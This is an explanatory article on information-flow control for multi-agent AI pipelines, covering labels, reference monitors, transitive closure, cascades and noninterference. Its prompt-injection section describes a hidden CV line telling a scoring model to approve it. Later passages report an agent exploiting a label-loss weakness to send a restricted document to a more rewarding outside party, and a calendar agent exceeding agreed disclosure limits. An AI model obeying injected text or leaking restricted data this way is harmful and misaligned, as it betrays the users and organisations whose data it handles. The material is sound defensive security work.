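# Information-flow control for multi-step AI agent pipelines: hop-by-hop and transitive security policies

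## What is an agent pipeline, and what does information-flow control promise?

Information-flow control is a family of computer security methods that govern where information may travel inside a system and where it may leave. Ordinary access rules decide who can open a file, while information-flow control governs what happens to the contents afterwards, including anything a program computes from them. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s, with government and military computers as the standard case. In the mid-2020s, others began to apply it to AI agents, which are programs that let a large language model take actions as well as answer questions. Information-flow control promises that nothing from a given source will reach a given destination unless someone with authority releases it, and ordinary code enforces this whatever the model does.

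### Agents, pipelines and hops

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it request tools, which are functions that search a database, read a mailbox or send a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a loop. The program gives the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. The program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. The model can act only through the program, so the program can refuse any call. But every result is added to the same conversation, so any later request may depend on anything already in it.

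A pipeline links several such parts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use an office task as their example: an assistant prepares a report from approved records, delegates review of the draft to a second agent, and delivers the result to a recipient outside the organisation. The model that plans the work and hands out the pieces is the orchestrator. Each transfer of data between two parts of the pipeline is a hop, and in its simplest form this task has four:

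1. The records pass from the store to the orchestrator.
2. The draft passes from the orchestrator to the reviewing agent.
3. The corrected text passes from the reviewing agent back to the orchestrator.
4. The finished report passes from the orchestrator to the outside recipient.

If the orchestrator sends the records to a hosted analysis service instead of processing them locally, it adds another hop and another party who sees them. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. An agent with access to a document may lack permission to send it.

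Data seldom crosses a hop unchanged. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical loss of context, in which the orchestrator gives the second agent a partial summary of the user's task. That agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. By the last hop, the report may not share a single sentence with the records, and readers cannot tell from the text alone what it is based on.

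### What access control leaves open

The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* defines access control in terms of subjects (users or processes), operations (reading, writing) and objects (files, network connections). An enforcement mechanism authorises a subject's request to perform an operation on an object. In the report task, this mechanism decides whether the orchestrator may read the records and whether it may use the mail service. If it may do both, access control does not stop it from mailing a salary figure to a stranger, because both the read and the use of mail are legitimate.

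Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) identified this gap in the operating systems of its day. Most access control mechanisms, she wrote, control immediate access to objects but ignore the paths along which a set of access rights, taken together, lets information flow. Her model therefore separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), Sabelfeld and Myers explain why stricter access lists cannot close the gap. To keep a file confidential by access control alone, its owner would have to admit only programs that never leak its contents, and access control cannot identify those programs. Encryption is similarly limited because it protects a message in transit but does not control what the receiving program does after decryption. Denning still thought a practical system needs both access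 control and flow control.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can also manipulate an agent through the text it reads. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it, and the model may comply. Language models are vulnerable because they predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Databases can enforce such a boundary, so programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack. David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete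 remedy and recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

### Labels, sources and sinks

A pipeline therefore has to track who may see a piece of data and how much that data should be allowed to influence. Information-flow control does this with a confidentiality label, which records who may read the data, and an integrity label, which records how far the system can trust it. Restricted or untrusted data enters at a source, such as the records store or an incoming email, and leaves or causes an effect at a sink, such as outgoing mail or a payment.

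Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on building these methods into its own agent products, reduces the procedure to three steps: label the data, propagate the labels, and check them before acting. Propagating labels while the system runs is called taint tracking, which copies labels from inputs to everything the system computes from them. In the report task, the records enter with a confidential label, which passes to the draft and then to the reviewed version. The restriction therefore still applies at the last hop, even if the reviewer has rewritten every line.

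The check belongs in a reference monitor, a component outside the model that must approve every protected action before it happens. The idea goes back to security studies for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, and the usual reference is Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The monitor's value depends on covering every protected action, which Zhou and Zhang point out is harder with agents because one action can set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. With complete coverage, a model influenced by injected text can still request a forbidden action, but the monitor uses the labels and a fixed policy to refuse it.

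### Denning's lattice

Denning's model has a set of security classes, which serve as labels, and a relation between them. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The smallest useful case has two classes, L for public information and H for confidential information. Information may flow within a class or from L to H, but not from H to L.

A combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. With two levels, L ⊕ L is L, and any combination that includes H is H: a report that mixes a press release with a confidential record is confidential. In general, if a program computes a value from inputs with classes A₁ to Aₙ and puts it in a place with class B, the model requires that

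A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

If the destination has a fixed class, as an outside mailbox does, the system tests this condition and blocks the transfer if it fails. When the destination is something that can change class, such as a working draft, the system may instead raise the draft's label until the condition holds.

Denning showed that, under modest assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This is the lowest class into which both may flow, and ⊕ must return it. The relation must also be transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Copying a into b and then b into c has the same result as copying a directly into c, so Denning argued that a policy allowing the two steps but forbidding the direct copy would be inconsistent.

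Classes don't have to be ranked in a single order. In one of Denning's examples, each class is a set of categories drawn from medical, financial and criminal, and information may flow only to a place whose set includes every category in the information's own set. Work on agents often labels data with the set of permitted readers instead. Costa and colleagues merge two such labels by taking their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

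This rule catches leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no right to see them yet. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the policy engine will not let the agent send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

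Integrity is the dual of confidentiality, an observation Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Biba. Confidentiality keeps information away from the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps out information from the wrong sources. Untrusted data must not flow into a trusted place, just as confidential data must not flow into a public one, but the reverse flows are allowed. Labels also merge in the opposite way. If an integrity label lists everyone who could have written to a document, the label on a combined text is the union of the lists, because any of those people may have shaped it. Such a label describes where data came from but doesn't guarantee that the data is correct, since a program can spoil trusted data by computing something wrongly.

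To handle confidentiality and integrity in one lattice, researchers invert the integrity scale, putting trusted (T) at the bottom and untrusted (U) at the top. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents this two-level scale as a common choice for agents. Pairing it with the confidentiality levels L and H gives four points, and moving up the lattice always means more restriction.

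| Label | Typical data | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) trusted, public | the user's request, by default | all four labels |
| (T, H) trusted, confidential | a result from a company database | (T, H) and (U, H) |
| (U, L) untrusted, public | a page from the public web | (U, L) and (U, H) |
| (U, H) untrusted, confidential | a summary of the database result and the web page | (U, H) only |

Neither of the two middle labels may flow into the other, and merging them gives (U, H). Microsoft applies this to a coding assistant that reads an issue (a report or request) in a public repository, where strangers can write. The assistant then reads files from a private repository, and the combined label bars it from posting in public. An assistant that has worked with only public or only private material can finish without interruption.

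Merging data can only make labels more restrictive, so a strict system would never release the report in the example to the outside recipient. Working systems therefore need two kinds of authorised exception. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality restriction, as when a records officer clears a summary for the outside recipient. Rewording a confidential paragraph does not declassify it. Endorsement treats less trusted data as more trusted, as when an employee verifies an address from an incoming email and lets the agent send messages to it.

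### Explicit and implicit flows

The flows so far have mostly been explicit: a program copies data, or computes something directly from it, and passes the result on.

```
draft := salary
send(draft)
```

An implicit flow works through a decision. The following program adapts an example from Denning, with a as the secret and b as a public value:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

No statement copies a into b, yet anyone who sees b at the end knows whether a was 0. This holds even when the program skips the assignment, because a b that still equals 1 reveals that a was not 0. A monitor that updates b's label only when b is assigned will therefore miss the flow whenever the condition is false. Agents constantly make decisions that can leak information in this way. For example, an agent might read a confidential medical note and then decide whether to book a meeting. That decision can reveal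 something about the note even if the booking contains none of its text. The system built by Costa and colleagues stops explicit flows, but someone who observes the agent's tool calls can still infer something from its choices. They accept this limit and argue that preventing such inferences would come close to banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

Noninterference rules out both kinds of flow. This property holds when changing the restricted inputs cannot change what an unauthorised observer sees. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two weeks might have identical free slots, but one busy hour is an ordinary meeting in the first week and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers different times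 in the two weeks, it has leaked the reason, even though either offer looks proper by itself.

### Two kinds of check

A hop-by-hop check allows or blocks each transfer based on the sender, the receiver and the currently visible policy, without considering the data's earlier history. In agent pipelines, this means a guard judges every tool call in isolation, which Pandey and colleagues call the dominant safeguard today. An end-to-end check compares the data's original sources with its destination, however many hops lie between. It depends on provenance, the record of the sources and steps behind a piece of data. At the last hop of the report task, a hop-by-hop check confirms only that the orchestrator is allowed to send mail and the recipient is allowed to receive it. An end-to-end check also detects that the report draws on records the recipient is not allowed to read. It can run at every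 hop, provided that the labels have been updated as the data moved.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) builds one guard of each kind. The local guard checks an item's current visible permission. The provenance guard checks the item's original restriction and any approval or authorised sanitisation since. If an ordinary reformatting step has changed a restricted item's visible permission to "allowed", the local guard releases the item but the provenance guard blocks it.

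An end-to-end check is also called a transitive check, which is different from a transitive policy. A transitive policy is a rule about permissions: if A may send to B and B may send to C, then A's information may reach C, as in Denning's lattice. In *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld give an example of a nontransitive policy, in which Alice may share with Bob and Bob with Charlie, but Alice's information may not reach Charlie by any route. Someone might similarly show photographs to friends but not to friends of friends. An intransitive policy does let Alice's information reach Charlie, as long as it passes through an intermediary trusted to control what is released. Only a transitive check can enforce the nontransitive policy without cutting Bob off from Charlie altogether, because the system has to know which of the information Bob sends came from Alice.

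## How can permitted hops add up to a forbidden flow?

A hop-by-hop check can be correct for every transfer and still let restricted data reach a forbidden destination. It covers only one sender and one receiver at a time, but the rule may forbid a flow between two parts of the pipeline that never exchange data directly. Whether a pipeline has this weakness depends on which hops its policy permits, and a short calculation can determine this before any agent runs.

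### The closure argument

Picture the pipeline as a map. Its points are the stores, agents, tools and outside recipients, and an arrow from x to y means that the policy permits a direct transfer from x to y. Three sets describe the situation:

- P is the set of permitted direct transfers.
- P* is the transitive closure of P: all pairs (x, y) such that a chain of one or more permitted hops leads from x to y.
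- F is the set of forbidden pairs. If (x, y) is in F, data from x must not reach y by any route.

Hop-by-hop checking is safe against relaying exactly when P* and F have no pair in common. The proof has two halves.

Suppose P* and F share no pair, but data from x has reached y and (x, y) is in F. The data travelled along a chain of hops that the check approved, so each hop is in P. Therefore (x, y) is in P*, which contradicts the assumption that P* and F share no pair.

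Suppose P* and F share a pair (x, y). Then some chain of permitted hops leads from x to y. The check decides each hop without using the data's earlier history, so it approves every hop in the chain. If every part along the way passes on what it received, data from x reaches y.

The argument assumes that every transfer goes through the check. A shared pair means that the policy makes the chain possible, not that any agent will complete it. If permissions change over time, P can include every hop that was ever open. This keeps the guarantee but may raise false alarms. For example, if the hop into a store opens only after the hop out of it has closed for good, the store cannot relay anything, but P still includes both hops.

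To compute P*, a program takes each part k in turn, checks every pair (x, y), and adds the pair to the set if x already leads to k and k already leads to y. With n parts this takes n³ steps, or only 216 for a pipeline of six.

### From HR records to a newsletter

Consider a company with a store of HR records (H) and an analyst agent (A) that studies them. A summary agent (S) writes digests of the analyst's work and of material in a press folder (R), which the company has already cleared for publication. A newsletter agent (N) turns digests into posts on the public web (W). The policy permits five hops:

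```
H → A → S → N → W
        ↑
        R
```

Each hop has an ordinary business reason. F contains only the pair (H, W), which means that HR data must not reach the public web. The closure of the five hops contains more pairs than the five hops themselves.

| From | Approved directly | Reachable only through other parts |
|---|---|---|
| H | A | S, N, W |
| A | S | N, W |
| S | N | W |
| N | W | none |
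| R | S | N, W |

P* has 13 pairs, and nobody approved 8 of them directly. One of those 8 is H to W, so hop-by-hop checking cannot keep HR data off the web. The last hop passes the check because the newsletter agent is permitted to publish, as its job requires.

The other seven pairs are neither approved nor forbidden. The pipeline exists to carry information from R to W. H to N is more doubtful because it gives HR data to an agent whose output is public, and an administrator who saw it on the list might forbid it too.

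Removing a hop blocks all the data that uses it. Removing the hop from S to N takes H to W out of the closure, but it also removes R to N and R to W, so the newsletter loses its harmless press material. Removing N to W stops publication altogether. The company could instead keep the press material by removing H to A, which would deprive the analyst of the records, or A to S, which would deprive the summary agent of the analysis.

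Tracking the data's origin allows a finer repair. Items from the HR store carry the label {H}, items from the press folder carry {R}, and anything computed from both carries {H, R}. At the hop from N to W, the monitor blocks only items whose label includes H, so all five hops stay open and press material can still reach W. This works only if the summary agent processes HR and press material separately. If it handles both in one conversation, every digest it writes after the HR material arrives carries {H, R}, and the monitor blocks the press digests too.

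### When hop-by-hop checks are enough

A hop-by-hop check needs no help if three conditions hold:

1. The policy is transitive, so P* equals P.
2. The policy forbids exactly the pairs outside P.
3. No step drops a label without authority.

Under the first two conditions, P* and F cannot overlap, because P* equals P and F lies entirely outside P. The third condition keeps the visible label accurate, so the check at each hop applies to the right class of data. Lattice policies meet the first two conditions by design. The label then summarizes the data's history so far, and the monitor can check each hop using the current label and the destination.

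If a policy forbids every pair it does not permit, transitivity is also necessary, because any pair in P* but outside P is a forbidden flow that permitted hops can complete. By that strict standard, the HR pipeline has eight violations, including publication of the press releases.

The HR policy is nontransitive, and no choice of labels for the six parts can make it transitive, because any transitive policy that permits the five hops also permits H to W. Ahmadpanah and colleagues consider nontransitive policies a natural fit where labels belong to whole modules instead of individual variables, as they do in a pipeline that grants permissions agent by agent.

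### Relaying

The HR case is an example of relaying, one of four ways that acceptable steps can produce an unacceptable result. The others are losing a label when data is transformed, combining items that are harmless separately, and splitting a shared limit. Pandey and colleagues treat such failures as the agent-era form of the classical fact that security properties don't always hold when components are combined.

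Relaying requires no attacker. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes leaks in which a sensitive value reaches the wrong recipient even though nobody has compromised an agent or written a malicious prompt. Each added agent is one more party the value can reach. On the map, a new point with new arrows can enlarge P* but never shrink it. *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, addresses the same pattern by merging the results of local checks into one trace of the whole workflow, because planning, retrieval and sending steps that are each acceptable on their own may together form a forbidden chain from source to sink.

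*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a general policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability of violation. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the steps so far. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it cannot establish that the agent had read confidential deal data before writing the email. Human approval has a similar weakness, since a reviewer who sees only the final newsletter may be unable to tell where its figures came from.

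The problem also occurs in conventional software. *EMICRO* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026) studies microservices, the small networked programs that make up many web applications. In its example, a photo-sharing site has a front-end service that answers the public and also fetches access tokens from a credential service for its own use. Both hops are legitimate, but a flaw in the front end may cause it to forward a stranger's request to the credential service. A check on adjacent services cannot distinguish that request from one the front end made for itself.

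Putra and colleagues also want rules that P* cannot express. In their example, an image service may contact cloud storage only when a public user's request arrived through the front end. A call that the image service starts by itself breaks this rule, even though it uses the same permitted hop. A monitor therefore needs the order of the earlier hops as well as the set of reachable pairs.

### Losing a label in a transformation

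A check that reads labels can fail even when its rules are right, because an earlier step may have changed the label. The local guard in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* has this weakness by design, since it accepts the visible permission even after an ordinary relabelling. In the experiment, a planning agent could hand a restricted document to a specialist in its own organisation or to a more rewarding one outside. Whether the agent exploited the weakness varied sharply between models.

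Reachability can express label loss if each point on the map pairs a place with a label. The summary agent then appears twice, as (S, restricted) and (S, open). Suppose the policy lets only open items travel from N to W. HR data then stays inside as long as no arrow leads from a restricted point to an open one. A reformatting tool that saves its output under a default label of "open" adds such an arrow, and the closure again connects the HR store to the web. This analysis covers only the arrows that somebody has put on the map, and a tool's documentation may omit its effect on labels.

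### The cascade problem

Military networks faced the combined problem of relaying and label loss in the 1980s. Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, traces the concern to a 1985 US Department of Defense workshop, where Stephen Walker and James Anderson raised it in separate working groups. The first published discussion is in an appendix to the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, which the US National Computer Security Center issued in 1987.

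Every computer system on such a network had an accreditation range, the set of classification levels that officials trusted it to keep apart. Under an Interconnection Rule, a system could send information only to a neighbour whose range included the information's level or a higher one. This was a hop-by-hop check, because each system needed a record of only its immediate neighbours' ranges. According to the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, the rule ensures that systems receive only information whose sensitivity they are accredited to handle. Other risks depend on the whole network, and whether they stay within bounds is "no longer determinable locally".

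The standard example joins two systems, each accredited for two adjacent levels:

```
Upper system          Lower system
TOP SECRET
SECRET      <------>  SECRET
                      CONFIDENTIAL
```

All users of the upper system have at least a SECRET clearance, and all users of the lower system have at least a CONFIDENTIAL one. Either system can fail, and officials accepted the risk that a failure in one might expose material one level too low. The link lets two such failures affect the same material. If the upper system's protection fails, TOP SECRET material can be labeled SECRET and cross the link without breaking the rule. If the lower system's protection also fails, users with only a CONFIDENTIAL clearance can get the material. The network now spans three levels, though nobody judged either system strong enough for more than two.

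Millen makes the comparison numerical. A risk index measures the danger of a downgrade from one level to another, and a system's penetration resistance is the highest risk index it is strong enough to support. In one of his examples, the risk index is 2 from TOP SECRET to SECRET, 1 from SECRET to CONFIDENTIAL and 3 for the full drop. If each of the two systems above is just strong enough for its own range, their resistances are 2 and 1. Millen defines a path's resistance as the highest resistance an intruder must overcome along it, which here is 2. The path's risk index is 3, which exceeds its resistance, so the network has a cascade problem. Replacing either system with one of resistance 3 would solve it.

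For larger networks Millen uses the closure computation with numbers in place of yes and no. The points are pairs of a system and a level, and p(x, y) is the resistance of the weakest known path from x to y. For each intermediate point k, the program replaces

p(x, y) with min( p(x, y), max( p(x, k), p(k, y) ) ).

It then compares every result with the risk index for the same pair.

An intruder has to defeat both systems, so taking the highest resistance may look too pessimistic. Millen discusses a 1989 argument by T. M. P. Lee that two systems with independent flaws can resist an intruder about as well as one system of the next higher grade. Lee conceded that independence is hard to demonstrate, and Millen adds that two systems may run the same operating system or share a flawed design. Agents that run on the same language model are similarly hard to treat as independent.

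The *Trusted Network Interpretation* offers a quicker test, the nesting condition. It holds if, for every two systems, the accreditation ranges share no levels or one contains the other. The condition rules out cascades when all levels form a single ranking, although it also rejects some harmless networks. Millen's counterexample shows that it can miss cascades when labels combine a level with a set of categories. Agent systems that label data with sets of readers also lack a single ranking, so they cannot rely on this test.

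Millen also shows that a group of components approved together cannot always be safely treated as one component. He connects a system accredited for TOP SECRET and SECRET to a stronger one accredited for TOP SECRET, SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL, and this network has no cascade problem. An analyst might then treat the pair as a single system strong enough for all three levels and connect it to another system that handles SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL. Analysis of the simplified network finds no problem, but TOP SECRET material can drop to SECRET in the weaker original system, pass through the strong one at SECRET, and drop to CONFIDENTIAL in the new system. Millen proves that the simplification is safe if every component that handles several levels is strong enough for the whole group's range. An agent pipeline that passed review as a unit may likewise need a fresh analysis when it becomes a step in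 a longer one.

The 1987 document also suggests cutting links, or encrypting data end to end so that intermediate systems can relay it but not read it. Encryption does not help when the systems in the cascade have to read the data, as the summary agent in the HR pipeline does.

### Combining items that are harmless apart

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives an example in which one agent contributes 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. The policy protects the complete code. A check can correctly clear each fragment for the requester, and the requester still ends up with the code.

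Reachability cannot express this rule, because F lists pairs of one source and one destination, and both pairs here are permitted. The policy has to forbid a set of sources from reaching the same destination together. An ordinary lattice has the same limitation. If classes A and B may each flow to C, then by definition their least upper bound may flow to C as well. Restricting the combination more than its parts requires an additional rule, such as one that gives the joined code its own class. If the fragments travel separately and the recipient joins them, the monitor must also track what that recipient already has.

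Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that such combinations can defeat component-by-component checks. Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities and rules, where a rule fires only when all its inputs are present. The closure cl(X) contains everything that a set of capabilities X can eventually produce, and X is safe if cl(X) contains nothing forbidden. The theorem states that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Its proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule:

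{u₁, u₂} → f.

The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because neither can trigger the rule alone, but their union triggers it and produces f. The access code example has the same structure.

Spera concedes that logicians and researchers on concurrent systems have long known the same mathematical structure, and presents the contribution as its application to AI agents. The theorem also covers less than the title suggests, because it only considers combining starting capabilities while the rules stay fixed. In an ordinary map, where every arrow has one input, anything reachable from two starting points together is reachable from one of them alone, and Spera infers that the failure cannot arise there. But relaying, the simplest case of unsafe composition, does arise there, because it comes from combining hops. Neither the hops H to A and A to S nor the hops S to N and N to W bring HR data to the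 web on their own, but all four together do.

Two of the paper's other claims fail under its own definitions. Spera states that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But in the three-capability example, u₁ and u₂ each yield one capability alone and three together. The guarantee for a step-by-step method of choosing capabilities depends on this claim, so it fails too. Spera also classifies the problem of recognising a minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe when any single member is removed, as coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely. But computing the closure of the set, and of the set with each member removed in turn, solves the problem. Spera's own algorithm computes each closure in linear time, so the classification could be right only if the complexity classes P and NP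 are equal.

Spera's criterion for groups is still useful. A team of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, so a designer who can list the dangerous combinations can test a proposed team against them. Spera also examined 900 tool-use traces from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step requiring several inputs at once. The figure indicates how common this structure is in multi-tool work, but Spera does not present the traces as safety incidents.

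### Splitting a shared limit

Some policies permit a flow but limit its amount. Suppose a company lets an outside auditor receive up to ten personnel records a week, and three agents can send them. If each agent's check applies the limit separately, the auditor could receive thirty. No forbidden pair appears, because the store is allowed to send to the auditor. P* records whether data can arrive, but not how much. Origin labels alone do not solve the problem either, since all thirty records correctly carry the same label.

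A single agent can also exceed a limit by splitting a disclosure across several actions. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. One model went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. Screening each action against the task's purpose made no measurable difference, but a guard that kept a running total prevented every overrun.

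When several agents share a limit, their requests have to count toward one total. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks session history and budgets to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides requests one at a time. Suppose nine of the ten permitted records have been sent and two agents each request another at the same moment. If the monitor checks both requests against a count of nine, it will approve both, and the auditor will receive eleven records. The monitor therefore has to reserve the tenth place for one agent before it considers the other's request.

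## If no direct flow is allowed, is an indirect one allowed?

Suppose a policy lets a records store (A) send to a reviewer (B) and lets B send to an outside recipient (C), but doesn't let A send directly to C. One company may write this policy because the reviewer redacts records before they leave, so it wants information from A to reach C through B. Another may write the same policy because the reviewer reads the records but also writes separate notes, and C should get only the notes. This company wants no information from A to reach C, even through B.

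The first policy is intransitive and the second is nontransitive.

| Policy | A's data straight to C | A's data through B to C | B's own data to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Intransitive | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Nontransitive | blocked | blocked | allowed |

Checking only the arrows cannot distinguish the last two policies. To distinguish them, a definition of security must cover what C can observe as well as which transfers take place.

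### Noninterference and the purge function

Goguen and Meseguer introduced such a definition, noninterference, in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates it for a simple machine. The machine starts in state s₀. An action a performed in state s moves the machine to state step(s, a) and returns output(s, a) to whoever performed it. After a sequence of actions α, the machine is in state run(s₀, α).

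Each action a belongs to a security domain, dom(a), which might be a user, a store or an agent. The policy is a relation ⇝ between domains, where u ⇝ v means that u may interfere with v, that is, u's actions may affect what v observes. Every domain may interfere with itself.

The purge function takes a sequence and a domain v, and deletes every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. With ε for the empty sequence, Rushby defines it one action at a time:

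```
purge(ε, v)     = ε
purge(a · α, v) = a · purge(α, v)   if dom(a) ⇝ v
                = purge(α, v)       otherwise
```

The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Rushby compares the final action a to an experiment that a domain performs to learn about the earlier sequence. The machine is secure if the result is the same as it would have been without the forbidden actions.

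In the example, A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C, but A may not interfere with C. Let a shared draft and C's mailbox both start at 0, and take three actions:

1. a₁: A writes 5 into the draft.
2. b: B copies the draft into C's mailbox.
3. a₂: A writes 9 into the draft.

C then reads the mailbox and finds 5. Purging the sequence for C deletes a₁ and a₂ and leaves only b. In that run B copies the original 0, so C finds 0. The two results differ, so the machine is insecure. If b had instead put one of B's own notes in the mailbox, C would have found the same note in both runs.

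The equation keeps B's actions fixed, so it can miss a leak when B is an agent. Suppose B reads the 5 and then performs a new action, "send 5 to C". Purging keeps this action because it belongs to B, so C receives 5 in both runs and the equation is satisfied. Noninterference constrains only the machine, not what its users decide to type. To cover an agent, the machine has to include the program that chooses the agent's actions, so that removing A's actions can also change what B sends.

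### Transitive policies are multilevel policies

In a multilevel policy, every domain has a clearance from a partially ordered set of labels, and u ⇝ v holds exactly when v's clearance is equal to or higher than u's. Rushby proves that the multilevel policies are exactly the transitive ones.

A policy defined by clearances is transitive because the ordering of clearances is transitive. Conversely, any transitive policy can be expressed with clearances. Two domains belong to the same class if each may interfere with the other, and one class ranks at or below another if a member of the first may interfere with a member of the second. Because the policy is transitive, it doesn't matter which members are compared. Two different classes cannot each rank at or below the other, since their members would then belong to the same class. The classes therefore form a partial order, and each domain's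 class can serve as its clearance. Rushby notes that Denning found an essentially similar result in 1976.

It follows that no assignment of one clearance per domain can express a policy that depends on an intermediary. Rushby's downgrader shows what happens to someone who tries. Information may rise freely through the US levels from Unclassified to Top Secret, but it may come down only through a trusted Downgrader, for instance from Top Secret to Confidential. Adding every arrow that transitivity requires creates a loop:

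Confidential → Secret → Top Secret → Downgrader → Confidential.

All four domains may now interfere with each other, so the construction gives them a single clearance and no longer distinguishes Confidential from Top Secret.

### The encryption controller

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Plaintext arrives at a component called Red. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto. The header goes through another component, Bypass, and stays readable because network switches need it. A fourth component, Black, puts the two parts back together and sends the message out. The policy has four arrows:

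```
Red ⇝ Crypto      Crypto ⇝ Black
Red ⇝ Bypass      Bypass ⇝ Black
```

Rushby calls this channel control, because the policy fixes the channels through which information may pass. The purge equation cannot express it, because purging for Black deletes everything Red has done. Black would then have to behave as if no message had ever arrived, which is never true of a working controller. Adding an arrow from Red to Black fixes this, but it also permits a wire that bypasses the encryption unit.

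Rushby then considers a policy with A ⇝ B, B ⇝ C and no arrow from A to C. The only satisfactory interpretation he finds under the purge equation is that B consists of two isolated parts, one that receives from A and one that sends to C. He thinks it more natural to treat the parts as separate domains, which makes the policy transitive, and concludes that intransitive policies have no useful meaning under this definition. That conclusion is right for an encryption controller, but the company whose reviewer keeps separate notes wants this isolation.

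### Haigh and Young's repair

Goguen and Meseguer had hoped to cover channel control in their 1982 paper, but their method was incorrect, as they recognised two years later. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment, published in 1986 and in a more polished version in 1987. They delete an action by A only if no later chain of permitted actions could have carried its effects to C, so they must look at the whole sequence that follows the action.

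Haigh and Young described the test informally, and Rushby makes it exact with a function called sources. It collects the domains that can still influence u through the actions in a sequence:

```
sources(ε, u)     = {u}
sources(a · α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}
                        if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u)
                  = sources(α, u)   otherwise
```

The new function, ipurge, keeps an action a at the head of a sequence a · α if dom(a) is in sources(a · α, u), and deletes it otherwise. The security equation stays the same except that ipurge replaces purge. For the three actions in the example, the calculation starts at the end:

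| Remaining sequence | Sources for C | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ | {C} | delete a₂, because A may not interfere with C |
| b, a₂ | {B, C} | keep b, because B may interfere with C |
| a₁, b, a₂ | {A, B, C} | keep a₁, because A may interfere with B, and B acts later |

The result is the shorter run a₁, b, in which A writes 5 and B copies it, so C finds 5, as in the full run. The flow through B now satisfies the equation.

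It still catches a bypass. Suppose a faulty machine lets C read the draft directly. C finds 9 after the full sequence but 5 after a₁ and b alone. The results differ because a₂ reached C without any later action by B.

For transitive policies, purge and ipurge delete the same actions, so the original definition is a special case of the new one. Rushby suggests treating the intransitive theory as standard and calls it a historical accident that the transitive theory came first.

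The repaired definition restricts only the route that information takes. A Bypass that copied whole message bodies into the headers would satisfy it, because everything would still pass through Bypass. Rushby treats the proper behaviour of Crypto and Bypass as a separate problem, and solving it requires rules for safe release.

### Two objections

Roscoe and Goldsmith tried and failed to use Haigh and Young's definition to reason about a downgrader. In 1999 they proposed two alternative definitions based on the idea that the system should look deterministic to a low-security user. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) translates between Roscoe and Goldsmith's mathematical setting and Rushby's machines to compare the definitions. Under one translation, one of the two is the original purge equation applied to an intransitive policy.

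That definition requires strict mediation. The machine itself may not carry any information past the downgrader, so secret information comes down only if the downgrader chooses its actions based on what it has seen. This fits an officer who reads a secret file and types a cleared summary, but it rules out an automatic encryption unit, whose output depends on Red's messages without anyone choosing it. Roscoe and Goldsmith's other definition, which takes outputs into account, needs a different translation and corresponds to a weaker condition.

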